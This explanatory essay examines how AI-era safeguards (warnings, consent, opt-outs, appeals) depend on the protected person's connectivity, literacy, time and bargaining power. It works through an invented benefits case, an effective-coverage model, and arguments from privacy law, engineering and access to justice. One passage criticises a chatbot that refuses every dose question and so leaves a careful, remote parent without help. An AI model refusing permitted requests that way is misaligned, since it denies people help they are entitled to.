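# Safeguards that assume capacities the protected person does not have

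## What a safeguard asks of the person it protects

Organisations use AI systems to score applicants for loans and benefits, sort job candidates, and answer questions about health, money and law. These systems make mistakes, and people misuse them, so developers and regulators add safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm or put it right. Some safeguards work whatever the person at risk does. For example, a company can remove a dangerous function from its product before anyone uses it. Many others require that person to read a warning, refuse consent, find the setting that stops data collection, or file an appeal. These may do nothing for someone who is offline, reads with difficulty, has no free time or would lose too much by refusing.

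In one invented case, a woman in a rural district lives partly on a monthly cash benefit. Five people in her household share one phone, and the number is in her name. The benefits agency starts to use a scoring system that estimates household income from phone records, and five people's calls on one number make her look better off than she is. The agency stops the payments and texts her that her benefit has ended and that she may appeal online within 30 days. Her nephew has the phone that week on a building site two hours away. When she gets the phone back, she can read only the word "benefit" and a date, and nobody in the house has the data credit to open the appeal link.

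The scoring error is plausible. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, on AI in poorer countries, discusses the shortcomings of algorithms that use mobile phone data to identify poor people in Bangladesh.

On paper the woman has a safeguard, and the agency can truthfully report that everyone it cuts off has a right to appeal. She is the protected person, the one the appeal is meant to benefit. A protected person need not use the AI system, and she never does; a caseworker she has not met reads the score. A safeguard's demand is whatever the protected person must have or do before it works. Public-health researchers call this agentic demand.

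### Four capacities

Most of a safeguard's demands require one or more of four capacities. Connectivity means having a working device, a signal and money for data. Literacy means being able to read and write in the language of the notice, with enough practice at forms and menus to get through them. Time means having hours free from work and caregiving before any deadline. Bargaining power means being free to refuse or complain without losing something one needs.

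Some chatbots display a warning under their answers that advises users to check medical information with a doctor. The warning takes only a few seconds to read, but it helps only readers who can consult a doctor. Someone four hours from the nearest clinic may have only the chatbot's answer to rely on.

Consent is permission that an organisation must get before it uses a person's data or applies a system to them. It protects people only to the extent that they can refuse. A consent form does not protect an applicant who must accept an automated interview or lose the job, even if the applicant reads every word of it.

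An opt-out arrangement applies to everyone except those who act to leave it. A company might train its models on customers' messages unless a customer changes a setting. The customer first has to learn that the arrangement exists, which may never happen through ordinary use of the product, and then has to repeat the search with every other company that holds the same kind of data. Someone whose cousin posted a photo of them may have no account through which to opt out.

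An appeal is a request for a review of a decision by the body that made it or by another. It usually draws on all four capacities at once, just after the person has lost an income or a place.

| Safeguard | Connectivity | Literacy | Time | Bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Access to the screen where the notice appears, at the moment of danger | Reading a short text and judging whether it applies | Seconds, but again at every exposure | Some other option to turn to |
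| Consent | Often little, since many forms are on paper or at a counter | Reading long terms and foreseeing what follows from them | Minutes to hours for each organisation | High: a refusal must not cost the job, the loan or the treatment |
| Opt-out | An account, a device of one's own and a way to the right page | Knowing that the arrangement exists and following the steps to leave it | A separate search for each organisation, sometimes again after an update | Ability to do without any service that the organisation withdraws |
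| Appeal | Receiving the notice in time, then filing and sending documents | Reading the reasons, writing a reply, choosing evidence | Hours or days before a deadline, then a wait | Money to live on meanwhile, and no fear of the office concerned |

The entries describe each safeguard in its usual form, but safeguards can be redesigned. The World Bank wants to use voice calls on basic phones to bring AI advice to people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone. An agency could take appeals the same way. This would remove most of the reading and writing from the woman's appeal, but she would still face the deadline and whatever she fears from complaining about the office that pays her.

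### How many people lack them

In *Facts and Figures 2026*, the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. It is also higher in cities than in rural areas (82% against 63%) and higher among men than among women (79% against 74%).

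Lack of coverage explains only a small part of this. ITU estimates that 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so at least a fifth of the world's population has coverage but is offline. Price is one reason. ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan at 1.2% of national income per head worldwide and 6.1% in the least developed countries. The burden looks heavier when measured against household budgets. In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank analysis, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) calculate that 5 gigabytes of data cost more than 15% of the average person's budget in poorer countries, where food already takes around 60%.

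Phones are more common than internet connections, but far from universal. Worldwide, 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, according to ITU, but in low-income countries only 57% do. The rest borrow, share or go without, like everyone in the invented household except the woman whose name is on the contract. Many of the phones are not smartphones, so they may be unable to open a link sent by text message. People with a connection may also have little experience of using online services. Mahler and colleagues report that under 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email, web search or online transactions in 2023. If that estimate is anywhere near right, most of the people who count as online in those countries have never done the kind of task an online appeal requires.

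How many people count as literate depends heavily on how literacy is defined. The lowest common standard comes from UNESCO's statistics institute, which counts people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple sentence about everyday life (Montoya, *Measuring and Monitoring Literacy at the UIS*). UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a note for International Literacy Day 2025, reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. The adult literacy rate stood at 88%, up from 86% in 2015. The 739 million figure was still current in September 2026, when UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) repeated it.

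A person can pass that test and still be unable to complete an appeal form. The Survey of Adult Skills is a better guide. In it, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests what adults can do with written material. About 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 took part in the latest round, representing 673 million (OECD, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023*, 2024). Adults at Level 1 in literacy can follow short texts and organised lists where the information is clearly marked. Those below Level 1 can at best understand short, simple sentences. *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (Meierkord, 2025) reports from the same survey that one adult in four across the OECD reads at Level 1 or below.

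Two other headline figures from the survey are easy to confuse with that one. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of the 2026 report *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*, counts everyone who scores at or below Level 1 in either reading or arithmetic. That share is 31%, ranging from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile, with England at 24% and the United States at 37%. The OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* puts the share who lack the most basic proficiency in all three tested domains (reading, arithmetic and problem solving) at 18%. The 31% group matters for safeguards because its members typically struggle to pick one stated fact out of a short text, understand simple instructions and fill in basic forms.

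The OECD found that the share of adults with low skills rose significantly over the past decade in 11 of the 27 countries with two rounds of data. Ageing and migration account for part of the trend, and in Canada, England and five other countries the share fell once the OECD held the make-up of the population constant. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) puts the number of functionally illiterate adults in the United States at 57 million, or 28% of adults, up from 18% just over a decade earlier. It lists prescription directions and official forms among the things these adults struggle with.

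Some of the people at the bottom of the scale read well in another language. The latest survey included a short doorstep interview, in 43 languages, for people who could not manage the full questionnaire in the country's language. Of these respondents, 91% came from abroad and 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher. A notice in their own language would remove much of the difficulty for them, but it would do little for a native speaker at Level 1.

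Time and bargaining power are harder to count this way because they depend on the situation. The same person may easily turn down a shop's loyalty scheme but have no real choice about a landlord's screening software. The OECD's results suggest that people who lack one of these things often lack others. Adults with low skills earn about 5 US dollars an hour less than those with medium skills, and three in ten are outside the labour market, compared with two in ten. They also report worse health. Someone who struggles with the form is therefore more likely than average to be short of money for data, and probably less able to risk a quarrel with an employer or a benefits office.

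### The chain from notice to protection

When a safeguard depends on the person it protects, that person must notice it, understand it, be able to act on it, and act, in that order. The action must then work.

In the invented case, the first link nearly fails because the phone is on a building site, and the second fails because the woman cannot read the message. Even if a neighbour reads it aloud and she understands it, she still needs data credit, an identity document and perhaps a morning in town, all within what remains of the 30 days. Even with those, she may not file, because she doubts that anyone will listen or because the agency also handles her mother's pension. If she does file, a reviewer has to find the error and restore the money. A reviewer who only looks at the same score again will confirm it.

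Effective coverage is the share of people at risk whom the safeguard in fact protects. For a safeguard of this kind it is the product of the chances at the five links:

Effective coverage = P(notice) × P(understand | notice) × P(able | notice, understand) × P(act | notice, understand, able) × P(works | notice, understand, able, act)

The upright bar means "given", so P(understand | notice) is the chance that a person who noticed the message understands it. With the chances defined this way, the product is exact without assuming that the links are independent. Suppose half of a group notices a message, and the same half could understand it. Then 50% get past the second link, but multiplying the two unconditional rates would wrongly give 25%.

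Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace the idea to a 1978 public health paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization. Health planners then judged a service largely by whether people had access to it. Tanahashi proposed following the service through successive stages instead. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* lists these stages as the people for whom the service is available, those who can use it, those who are willing to use it, those who do use it, and those who receive effective care.

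The 1978 paper had no method for measuring the losses, and few researchers cited it for about 30 years. The idea of multiplying the losses came from Peter Tugwell and colleagues in Canada, who did not refer to Tanahashi. In 1985 they described a treatment's performance as a sequence of conditional probabilities: whether it reaches the patient, whether the diagnosis is right, whether the clinician follows the guidelines, whether the patient keeps to the treatment, and whether the treatment works. Small losses at each stage multiply into a large one. Karim and de Savigny report that published studies often find effective coverage below 20% for treatments with an efficacy above 80%. They also credit Tugwell's team with finding in 2006 that the fall from efficacy to real effect is much steeper for the poorest patients than for the least poor, which bears directly on the woman's case.

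Looking only at whether a service is available can hide how few people it effectively covers. *Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services in hard-to-reach areas* followed antenatal care in remote parts of Bangladesh. Availability was 75%, but 50.3% of women lived within an hour's travel of the local health centre, 33.5% used the service, 13.6% received adequate care, and effective coverage was 0%.

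Dividing the figure for each stage by the figure for the stage before shows where people drop out. About two-fifths of the women who used antenatal care got adequate care (13.6 out of 33.5). The division is strictly valid only if everyone counted at one stage also passed the stage before, and the Bangladeshi study measured some of its stages separately. *Identifying implementation bottlenecks for maternal and newborn health interventions in rural districts*, from Tanzania, avoids this problem by counting people at a stage only if they passed the previous one, and always uses the whole target population as the denominator.

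Many of the losses in a health system are on the supply side, where the clinic is too far away or the staff do not follow the guidelines. When the model is applied to AI, an agency can make an online appeal form available to everyone at almost no cost, so it can easily score close to 100% on Tanahashi's first stage. The losses then tend to come later, at the links that depend on the protected person.

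### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, nine in ten of the people the scoring system wrongly cuts off have their own phone, read without trouble and can spare an afternoon. The other tenth live more or less as the woman does.

| Link | Most people: chance at this link | Most people: still in the chain | The affected tenth: chance at this link | The affected tenth: still in the chain | Everyone pooled: still in the chain |
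| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 0.8 | 80% | 0.5 | 50% | 77% |
| Understand | 0.9 | 72% | 0.6 | 30% | 68% |
| Able to act | 0.9 | 65% | 0.5 | 15% | 60% |
| Act | 0.7 | 45% | 0.5 | 7.5% | 42% |
| Action works | 0.9 | 41% | 0.7 | 5% | 37% |

For most people, the chance of getting their money is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 41%, although each step is likely to succeed. For the affected tenth, it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 5%, although no step has less than an even chance.

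A test that pools everyone reports 37%, and the 5% disappears inside it. The pooled figure is in fact almost blind to this group. If not one person in the affected tenth ever got a benefit back, the test would still report 37%, because nine-tenths of 41% is 36.7%. If the whole tenth did as well as everybody else, it would report 41%. A gap of four points separates total failure for these people from equal treatment, and a small test could easily miss it. (How many members of a small group a test needs is a statistical question of its own.)

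Measuring coverage over the wrong group can mislead as much as averaging can. Effective coverage is measured among the people at risk, here those wrongly cut off, and scoring errors may not fall evenly across claimants. A system that misreads shared phones will make most of its mistakes among people who share phones. Suppose people like the woman are a tenth of all claimants but half of those wrongly cut off. If coverage is 5% for them and 41% for everyone else, effective coverage is the midpoint, about 23%. A test on a representative sample of all claimants would still give 37%.

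The agency's own records would look better than either figure. In the first version of the example, 42% of those wrongly cut off file an appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. Fewer than 2% of the people who file belong to the affected tenth. A manager who reads only the appeal statistics would see a procedure that corrects most of the errors brought to it, and almost no sign of the people who never appealed.

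Perfecting one or two links would still leave most of the affected tenth uncovered. If the agency rewrites its message so well that everyone in this group who notices it also understands it, the group's coverage rises from 5% to 9%. Perfecting any one link raises it to 10.5% at most, and perfecting the two best-chosen links raises it to 21%. Karim and de Savigny credit Marcel Tanner and a co-author with pointing out, around 1990, that working on only one or two elements of a health programme has little effect on the final result. This is a reason for an agency with a limited budget to remove links altogether, since people can't drop out at a step they don't have to take.

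*From access to impact*, a framework for primary care, applies the same reasoning to reporting. It says clinicians should ask which stage a prevention activity has reached for each subgroup, rather than assume that offering it reduces risk. Funders should require figures for at least two stages beyond access, at least one broken down by social group, before anyone describes a programme as reducing inequities. For the appeal in the example, the shares who notice and understand the message, split by phone sharing (72% against 30%), would alone have exposed the problem.

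### Demands on the person and faults in the system

Some safeguards protect certain groups less for reasons unrelated to what those people can do. Language models learn from text, and Mahler and colleagues point out that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while text in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries is scarce. Models are often less accurate in those languages, and safeguards built on them are likely to be less accurate too. A filter that blocks dangerous medical advice in English may let the same advice through in Hausa, a West African language. The filter protects a Hausa user with a fast connection, a degree and free time no better than it protects anyone else who writes in Hausa.

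That is a fault in the system, and only the developer can fix it, with better data or a different filter. It lowers the last probability in the chain, that the safeguard works. A demand on the person lowers the earlier probabilities, and the safeguard's designer can reduce that demand without changing the model, by adjusting the channel, the deadline or the wording.

A safeguard that demands capacities a group lacks can look identical to one that is weaker for that group, because both leave the group with less protection. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a member of the group who has every capacity the safeguard demands. If that person would be protected, the demand is the problem. If not, the safeguard itself is weaker for the group. An English-only warning is an example of the first kind, since a Hausa speaker who also reads English can use it. A garbled machine translation into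 Hausa is an example of the second, since even skilled Hausa readers can't rely on it.

Both can occur in one case. The agency's scoring system misread a shared phone, and the woman could not have prevented the error. The appeal that should have corrected it then required her to have her own phone.

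## Three views of who should carry the work of protection

Every safeguard leaves somebody with work to do. When the benefits agency cut off the woman with the shared phone, she had to do nearly all of it: discover the error, prove it and file the appeal before the deadline. The agency could defend that arrangement by arguing that adults are entitled to run their own affairs. It could instead have built a scoring system that recognised shared phones, so that she had nothing to appeal, or paid someone to appeal for her. People have argued seriously for each of these approaches, mostly in fields older than AI, such as privacy law, road safety, medical devices and the study of courts.

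### Inform people and let them decide

Two people can want opposite things from the same AI system. A man with a chronic illness may want his chatbot to remember every symptom he has mentioned, while his sister wants hers to forget each conversation as soon as it ends. A regulator who bans the memory feature takes away something he wants, and a developer who turns it on for everyone without asking imposes it on her. The brother and sister know their own preferences better than the regulator or the developer does, so the easiest way to get both cases right is to explain the feature and ask them.

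Much of privacy law rests on this reasoning. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, the legal scholar Calo (2012) explains why US regulators usually respond to a new online business by requiring it to inform its customers. Preferences about privacy differ, so any minimum that officials set will be arbitrary for some people, while a duty to inform lets people who care little about their data trade it for things they value more. The duty is also easy to enforce, because officials only have to check whether a company described its practices accurately, not study every business model. It leaves room for services that nobody foresaw, whereas a flat ban on storing search queries might also have ruled out Google Flu Trends, which tracked flu through people's searches. Companies also resist it less than they resist prohibitions.

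There is also a moral argument from autonomy, and *Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* collects official statements of it. In the 1990s the Canadian government called notice and consent the core values of any code on personal information, and the European Parliament has promised in press releases to give people full control over their data. If a person's data is partly hers to govern, then anyone who decides for her, such as an expert who picks a safe setting, takes something from her, even if the decision is kind and correct and protects her from many other harms.

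This argument works only if consent is real, a condition European lawmakers wrote into the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under the regulation, consent counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person may withdraw it at any time. An organisation also should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there usually is between a citizen and a public authority. Supporters of notice therefore don't have to defend a form that a job applicant has no choice but to sign.

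Defenders of notice have to explain why so many notices fail. Calo accepts the evidence that few people read privacy policies, and that companies tend to write them at college level while Americans read on average at an eighth- or ninth-grade level. But Calo disputes that this shows notice itself fails, because lawmakers may have chosen the wrong kind. For example, a city could put up signs to warn pedestrians that some electric cars are silent, but people would soon stop noticing the signs. Regulators in the United States and Europe instead considered making the cars emit an engine noise. Lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that phone cameras make a shutter sound, so that people know when someone is photographing them. Calo calls this visceral notice. It works through a person's experience of the product, so a pedestrian who can't read hears the car as well as anyone else.

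Notices can also show people what has happened to them in particular. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ran a testing programme in which users saw a report of the data collected from their own computer and approved it before the browser sent it. Similarly, the benefits agency might call the woman and tell her, in her own language, that it has counted every call made on her phone as hers, and that she can press 1 if other people share the phone. This would still be only a notice, but it would require far less of her than the text message did.

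Calo also suggests how regulators could deal with a company that writes a bad notice on purpose. They could judge the notice by its result and require the company to show that people come away with an accurate picture of the product. The US Federal Trade Commission tried something like this in a 1973 settlement with RJR Foods, which could escape the settlement's requirements if an independent survey showed that its product no longer confused consumers. Under a rule like that, every reader who fails to understand counts against the company, so it has a reason to find out who those readers are.

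A notice may protect people who never see it. Calo cites the law professor Peter Swire, who argued that the privacy notices required of US financial firms, though mostly ignored by customers, forced many firms to trace for the first time where customer data went. California's law on chemical warnings led some manufacturers to discover that they were using a listed chemical and to drop it. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* argues that people need more information because systems are getting harder to understand, and that it would be imprudent to give up notice in exchange for strict privacy laws that the United States may never pass.

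Calo doesn't claim to have proved that visceral notice works. People may tune it out over time, some groups may not recognise the cues, and companies could use the same techniques to lull people. Most of the examples were proposals or laboratory findings when Calo wrote, so they show that critics had not tried everything, but not that the alternatives would succeed.

### Build the protection in

Warnings seem to take little labour because nobody adds up the time people spend reading them. Suppose a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous advice about doses, and its developer puts a warning that takes ten seconds to read under every health answer. If 50 million people read it once a week, that takes about 139,000 hours, or roughly 70 working years, every week. A team of 50 engineers who spent two years fixing the fault would use less labour than readers spend on the warning in two weeks. These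 numbers are invented, but the fix could take far more labour and still save time overall. In practice most people would skip the warning, which would save them the time but lose them the protection.

Economists who study law would assign the work of protection to the "cheapest cost avoider," Guido Calabresi's term in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That party is usually the developer, which knows how the system fails or can find out, and can protect every user with one change. Each user would have to learn about the fault from scratch and remember it when reading every answer.

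Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, apply similar reasoning to the many laws that require one party to give another information before a decision. They think better drafting would not solve the problem. A short disclosure leaves people ignorant of things that matter, a complete one overwhelms them, and for a complicated product there is seldom a workable length in between. Disclosures also compete with each other. A company can write a clear notice, but it can do nothing about the dozens of others that reach the same person that week. Schneider and Ben-Shahar therefore reject Calo's hope of a better notice. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

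Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that disclosure can harm the people it should help. Calo, though on the other side of the argument, describes one way this happens. Courts sometimes treat customers as having read terms that almost nobody reads, so the notice protects the company. Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the popularity of disclosure to politics, since it looks cheap and easy and lets lawmakers under pressure show that they have acted. They want lawmakers to decide which problems need a real response, and then work out what kind would help.

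Road safety supplied the clearest alternative. In the 1970s William Haddon, a physician who had led the first US federal agency for highway safety, distinguished between active measures, which each person must take on every occasion, and passive ones, which protect people whatever they do. A driver has to fasten a manual seat belt on every trip, while an airbag protects her without any action on her part. Haddon also argued that the most important cause of a harm need not be the best place to prevent it. A company that posts teacups, for example, can pack them well instead of trying to change how postal workers handle them. By the same logic, even if the woman lost her benefit partly because she couldn't read the message, it may be a mistake to start with her reading.

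A default protection is a passive measure in Haddon's sense, because it works without any action by the protected person. It removes every step from notice to protection except the last, so protection depends only on whether the safeguard works.

Chater and Loewenstein (2023) come to a similar position in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. Both are behavioural scientists who spent years designing remedies that help individuals make better choices, such as clearer labels and reminders, and both now think this focus was a mistake. They call it the i-frame, for individual, and contrast it with the s-frame, for system, which covers the rules and institutions people live under. They give the analogy of a slum where the landlords would like tenants to see illness as a matter of handwashing. Well-meaning researchers might test ways to get tenants to use more soap, which would achieve a little but draw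 attention away from rules on heating, sanitation and safe water.

A weak safeguard can be worse than none if it makes a strong one less likely. Chater and Loewenstein cite experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in which telling people about a scheme that steers households towards green electricity lowered their support for a carbon tax. Support rose again once people learned how little the scheme would achieve. The effect on support for policy seems to be real but small, judging by a pooled analysis of many studies cited in the same article. As evidence of motive, Chater and Loewenstein also note that companies that lobby against regulation have often paid for campaigns about personal responsibility, as the oil company BP did when it promoted a calculator for personal carbon footprints. A developer that faces a choice between a new rule and a new disclaimer has the same incentive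 to favour the disclaimer.

Chater and Loewenstein don't think that system-level rules always succeed. Many don't do what they were meant to do, and some backfire. Not all legal scholars accept the case against disclosure, either. "Defending Disclosure," in *The Regulatory Review*, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work.

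### The order of safety measures in engineering and law

Safety engineers have turned the preference for built-in protection into a fixed order. For a machine with an exposed blade, the engineer first tries to design the blade out. If the machine can't work without one, she fits a guard, perhaps one that stops the motor when somebody lifts it. She then uses stickers, manuals and training for whatever danger remains. This order puts the measures that depend least on the operator first. A machine without a blade can't cut anyone, a guard protects unless somebody defeats it, and a sticker works only if operators heed it on every shift, even when tired.

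EU lawmakers used this order for AI. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the relevant part of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate. Next, they must give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter, since it asked for design to reduce risks "as far as possible".

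This list does not include the woman with the shared phone. The information in the last step goes to the benefits agency, and the provider must consider the knowledge, education and training it can expect the agency's staff to have. The article does not require the provider to consider whether claimants can read. Its closest requirement is to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. Elsewhere in the Act, deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is in use and, on request, explain certain decisions. Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it probably would not cover a 30-day deadline that the agency sets for appeals.

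None of this is binding yet. Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, the date is 2 August 2028. A type of system lawfully on the market before its date gets a grace period, which ends if the design changes significantly. Machinery moves out of the Act's main rules and into its own law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit Article 9 where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

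Medical-device makers have worked with a similar order for longer. They have argued over how much a manufacturer may lower its estimate of a risk because it has told people about that risk, a question AI developers will also face. ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical-device risks, lists "information for safety" as the last of three ways to control a risk. The manufacturer applies its controls and then estimates the remaining risk. Suppose a drug pump delivers an overdose once in 1,000 uses. The manufacturer adds an instruction to the manual for nurses to check the dial, assumes that they will, and lowers its estimate to one in 10,000, although the pump itself hasn't changed.

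European standards officials objected to this in 2012, when they published an edition of the standard with annexes listing where it departed from EU law. One departure concerned the law's requirement that manufacturers tell users about the risks that remain after reduction. This implies that telling users does not itself reduce risk, so manufacturers were not to claim any further reduction for the information they gave.

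That goes too far if taken literally, because some devices are safe only if people follow the instructions. A filter that a nurse must attach before use is a real control, and she learns about it from the manual. In a technical report that accompanies the standard, ISO, the international standards body, gives guidance on distinguishing such instructions from disclosures of remaining risks. Instructions tell users what to do or avoid, while disclosures describe what may still go wrong so that users can decide whether to use the device. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts safety information last in its order of priority for risk controls and separately requires manufacturers to disclose remaining risks.

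The distinction also applies to chatbots. "This assistant can make mistakes" is a disclosure, and a developer who counted it as reducing risk would be making the pump manufacturer's error. "Show this dose to a pharmacist before you take it" is an instruction, which might reduce the risk, but only for users who follow it and can reach a pharmacist.

The same dispute exposed a weakness in the case for design. EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the standard let them stop once the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), writing for the organisations that certify devices in the EU, warned that a strict reading of the law gave manufacturers no point at which to stop, and that patients might lose access to safe and affordable devices. The AI Act's phrase "technically feasible" avoids some of this difficulty,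 but somebody must still decide how much usefulness a provider should give up for a little more safety.

### Keep the rights and supply someone to exercise them

Built-in protection covers only the failures that its designer foresaw. The woman would have kept her money if the people who built the scoring system had thought of shared phones, but the next version will miss something else. Someone then has to say that the decision was wrong, and a person who has just lost her income is in a poor position to do it. Supporters of assistance conclude that she should keep the right and have help using it, from a person, an organisation or a piece of software that takes the protective step for her or with her. Schneider and Ben-Shahar come close to this view. According to Calo, their article ends by pointing to the promise of advice.

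The classic account of why people need help is *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American law professor Marc Galanter. It divides the parties to disputes into repeat players, who often face similar cases, and one-shotters, who go to law once or twice in their lives. An insurance company is a repeat player and an injured pedestrian is a one-shotter. The company can draft the standard contract with the next dispute in mind, has specialists on hand, and knows the officials. Losing a case also matters less to the company, which has thousands, than to the pedestrian, who has only one.

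Repeat players can also "play for rules," in Galanter's phrase, which matters most for automated decisions. A one-shotter wants a good result in her own case, while a repeat player cares more about the rule that will govern the next thousand. It therefore settles disputes it might lose, to avoid a bad precedent, and fights those it expects to win. If the woman did appeal, the agency could quietly restore her payments and leave the scoring system as it was, and the next household with one phone would still lose its benefit.

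Better laws alone don't remove these advantages, because the repeat player is also better at using the new law. A free lawyer helps, but may know the field less well than the other side's specialists. Galanter put most hope in organising one-shotters into groups that can act like repeat players, as tenants' unions do. A claimants' association could notice that 40 of its members lost their benefits after lending someone a phone. It could refuse a quiet settlement for any one of them and demand a change to the system.

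In *Access to Justice* (1978), Mauro Cappelletti and Bryant Garth argued that a right means little without a workable way to enforce it. They drew on a large international study of how ordinary people fare in the courts, and they proposed judging a whole legal system by how effective its access is. If access were perfectly effective, the outcome of a dispute would depend only on its legal merits, not on differences in money, skill or stamina. They thought no country would fully reach this ideal, but that it shows reformers which obstacles to remove.

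Cappelletti and Garth described access-to-justice reform as coming in three waves. Governments first paid for lawyers for the poor. Reformers then found ways to represent interests, such as clean air, that are spread so thinly that no individual has reason to sue. Finally they began to change the procedures themselves, with small-claims courts, simpler rules and advisers who are not lawyers. Limiting data collection is also a thinly spread interest. Each opt-out request might take ten minutes and bring a benefit too small to notice, so it's sensible for nearly everyone to ignore it, even if together they lose a great deal.

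The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply the same thinking to complaints outside the courts. Under the principles, a grievance mechanism should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and should provide lessons that prevent later harm. A company that runs its own mechanism should also base it on dialogue with its users. Two of these criteria call for specific kinds of help. An accessible mechanism is known to its intended users and gives adequate assistance to those who face barriers. The official commentary names language, literacy, cost, location and fear of reprisal as barriers, a list close to the four capacities that safeguards demand. An equitable mechanism gives people reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take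 part on fair terms. A company that only publishes a complaints page would meet neither criterion.

The obvious objection to relying on advisers is that a good one can see only a few people a day, and far more people need advice than there are advisers. AI assistants could change this. Current models can read a letter aloud in another language, pick out the deadline, ask whether anyone else uses the phone, and draft the appeal. An assistant could file opt-outs with 300 companies as easily as with one, so the effort would no longer put people off. If it handled thousands of appeals against the same agency, it could detect that shared phones were a recurring issue, and so gain some of the advantages of a repeat player. Parts of this already exist. California's privacy law lets consumers authorise someone else to opt out for them, or opt out through a signal that their browser sends to every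 site. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have worked for about a decade on privacy assistants that learn a person's preferences and suggest settings to match.

To use an assistant, though, the woman would need the phone that she doesn't have, or a village office or helpline that runs the software. She would also have to trust the assistant. If the company that makes it also sells software to the agency, the company's loyalties are unclear, and if the assistant gets the deadline wrong, she loses the appeal. Agencies may also respond to a flood of machine-written appeals with machine-written refusals. These problems don't justify leaving her alone with the text message, but they suggest that the law should make whoever supplies the assistant answer to the person it acts for, as a lawyer must.

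### Where the views part

These positions are less opposed than their titles suggest. Someone could favour an engine sound for the silent car, a scoring system that recognises shared phones, and a claimants' association for errors nobody predicted. The main disagreement is over what to rely on when money and attention are short, and it depends largely on questions that evidence can answer.

Supporters of notice can accept any number of failed warnings, as long as well-designed ones change what people know and do. Their case would be weaker if even the best designs worked only for people who read easily and have time to spare. It would then rest mainly on the side effects of notice, such as banks tracing their own data.

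Whether a choice is real matters most to the same people, because their own argument depends on the freedom to refuse. The brother and sister who want different chatbot settings are free to choose, but an applicant whose landlord uses screening software is not. If most of the AI systems that can seriously hurt people are like the landlord's, consent offers little protection, however clear the form.

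The case for assistance depends on appeals finding errors. Even a skilled advocate can't help if reviewers just confirm the score. More help would be very worthwhile if reviewers correct most of the mistakes that reach them but few of the people who were wronged file appeals.

Getting help also takes several steps. The woman must know that the adviser exists, get to the office or borrow a phone, and believe that the trip is worthwhile. Free services may mostly attract confident, well-connected people, in which case they would reproduce the gap they were meant to close.

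The main objection to built-in protection is wrongful restriction, in which a default blocks or limits someone it was not meant to restrict. A chatbot that refuses every question about doses protects a careless user but leaves a careful mother who lives four hours from the nearest clinic without an answer. Calo's point about differing preferences is stronger here, because the people with the fewest alternatives may lose the most when a system refuses them. Much of this objection disappears if defaults can be precise, or easy to change for those who have good reason.

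The hardest disagreement is over what counts as proof that a safeguard works. Calo holds that a notice is meant to help people understand their situation, so a smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway is not evidence that the notice failed. A US federal judge relied on a similar distinction in 2011, when he blocked graphic cigarette warnings because they seemed designed to make people quit rather than to inform them. A supporter of built-in protection would instead count how many smokers fall ill. If appeals against a scoring system doubled, someone who runs a legal aid office might conclude that people were at last using their rights, while an engineer might conclude that the system was making too many mistakes.

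The choice of research method can favour remedies aimed at individuals. Chater and Loewenstein observe that policymakers who treat the randomised trial as the best evidence end up with more evidence about these remedies, because individuals are easy to assign at random. A benefits agency can send a reworded message to half of its claimants and the old one to the rest, but it can't easily put half of them under a different law.

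## Whether warnings and reminders change what people do

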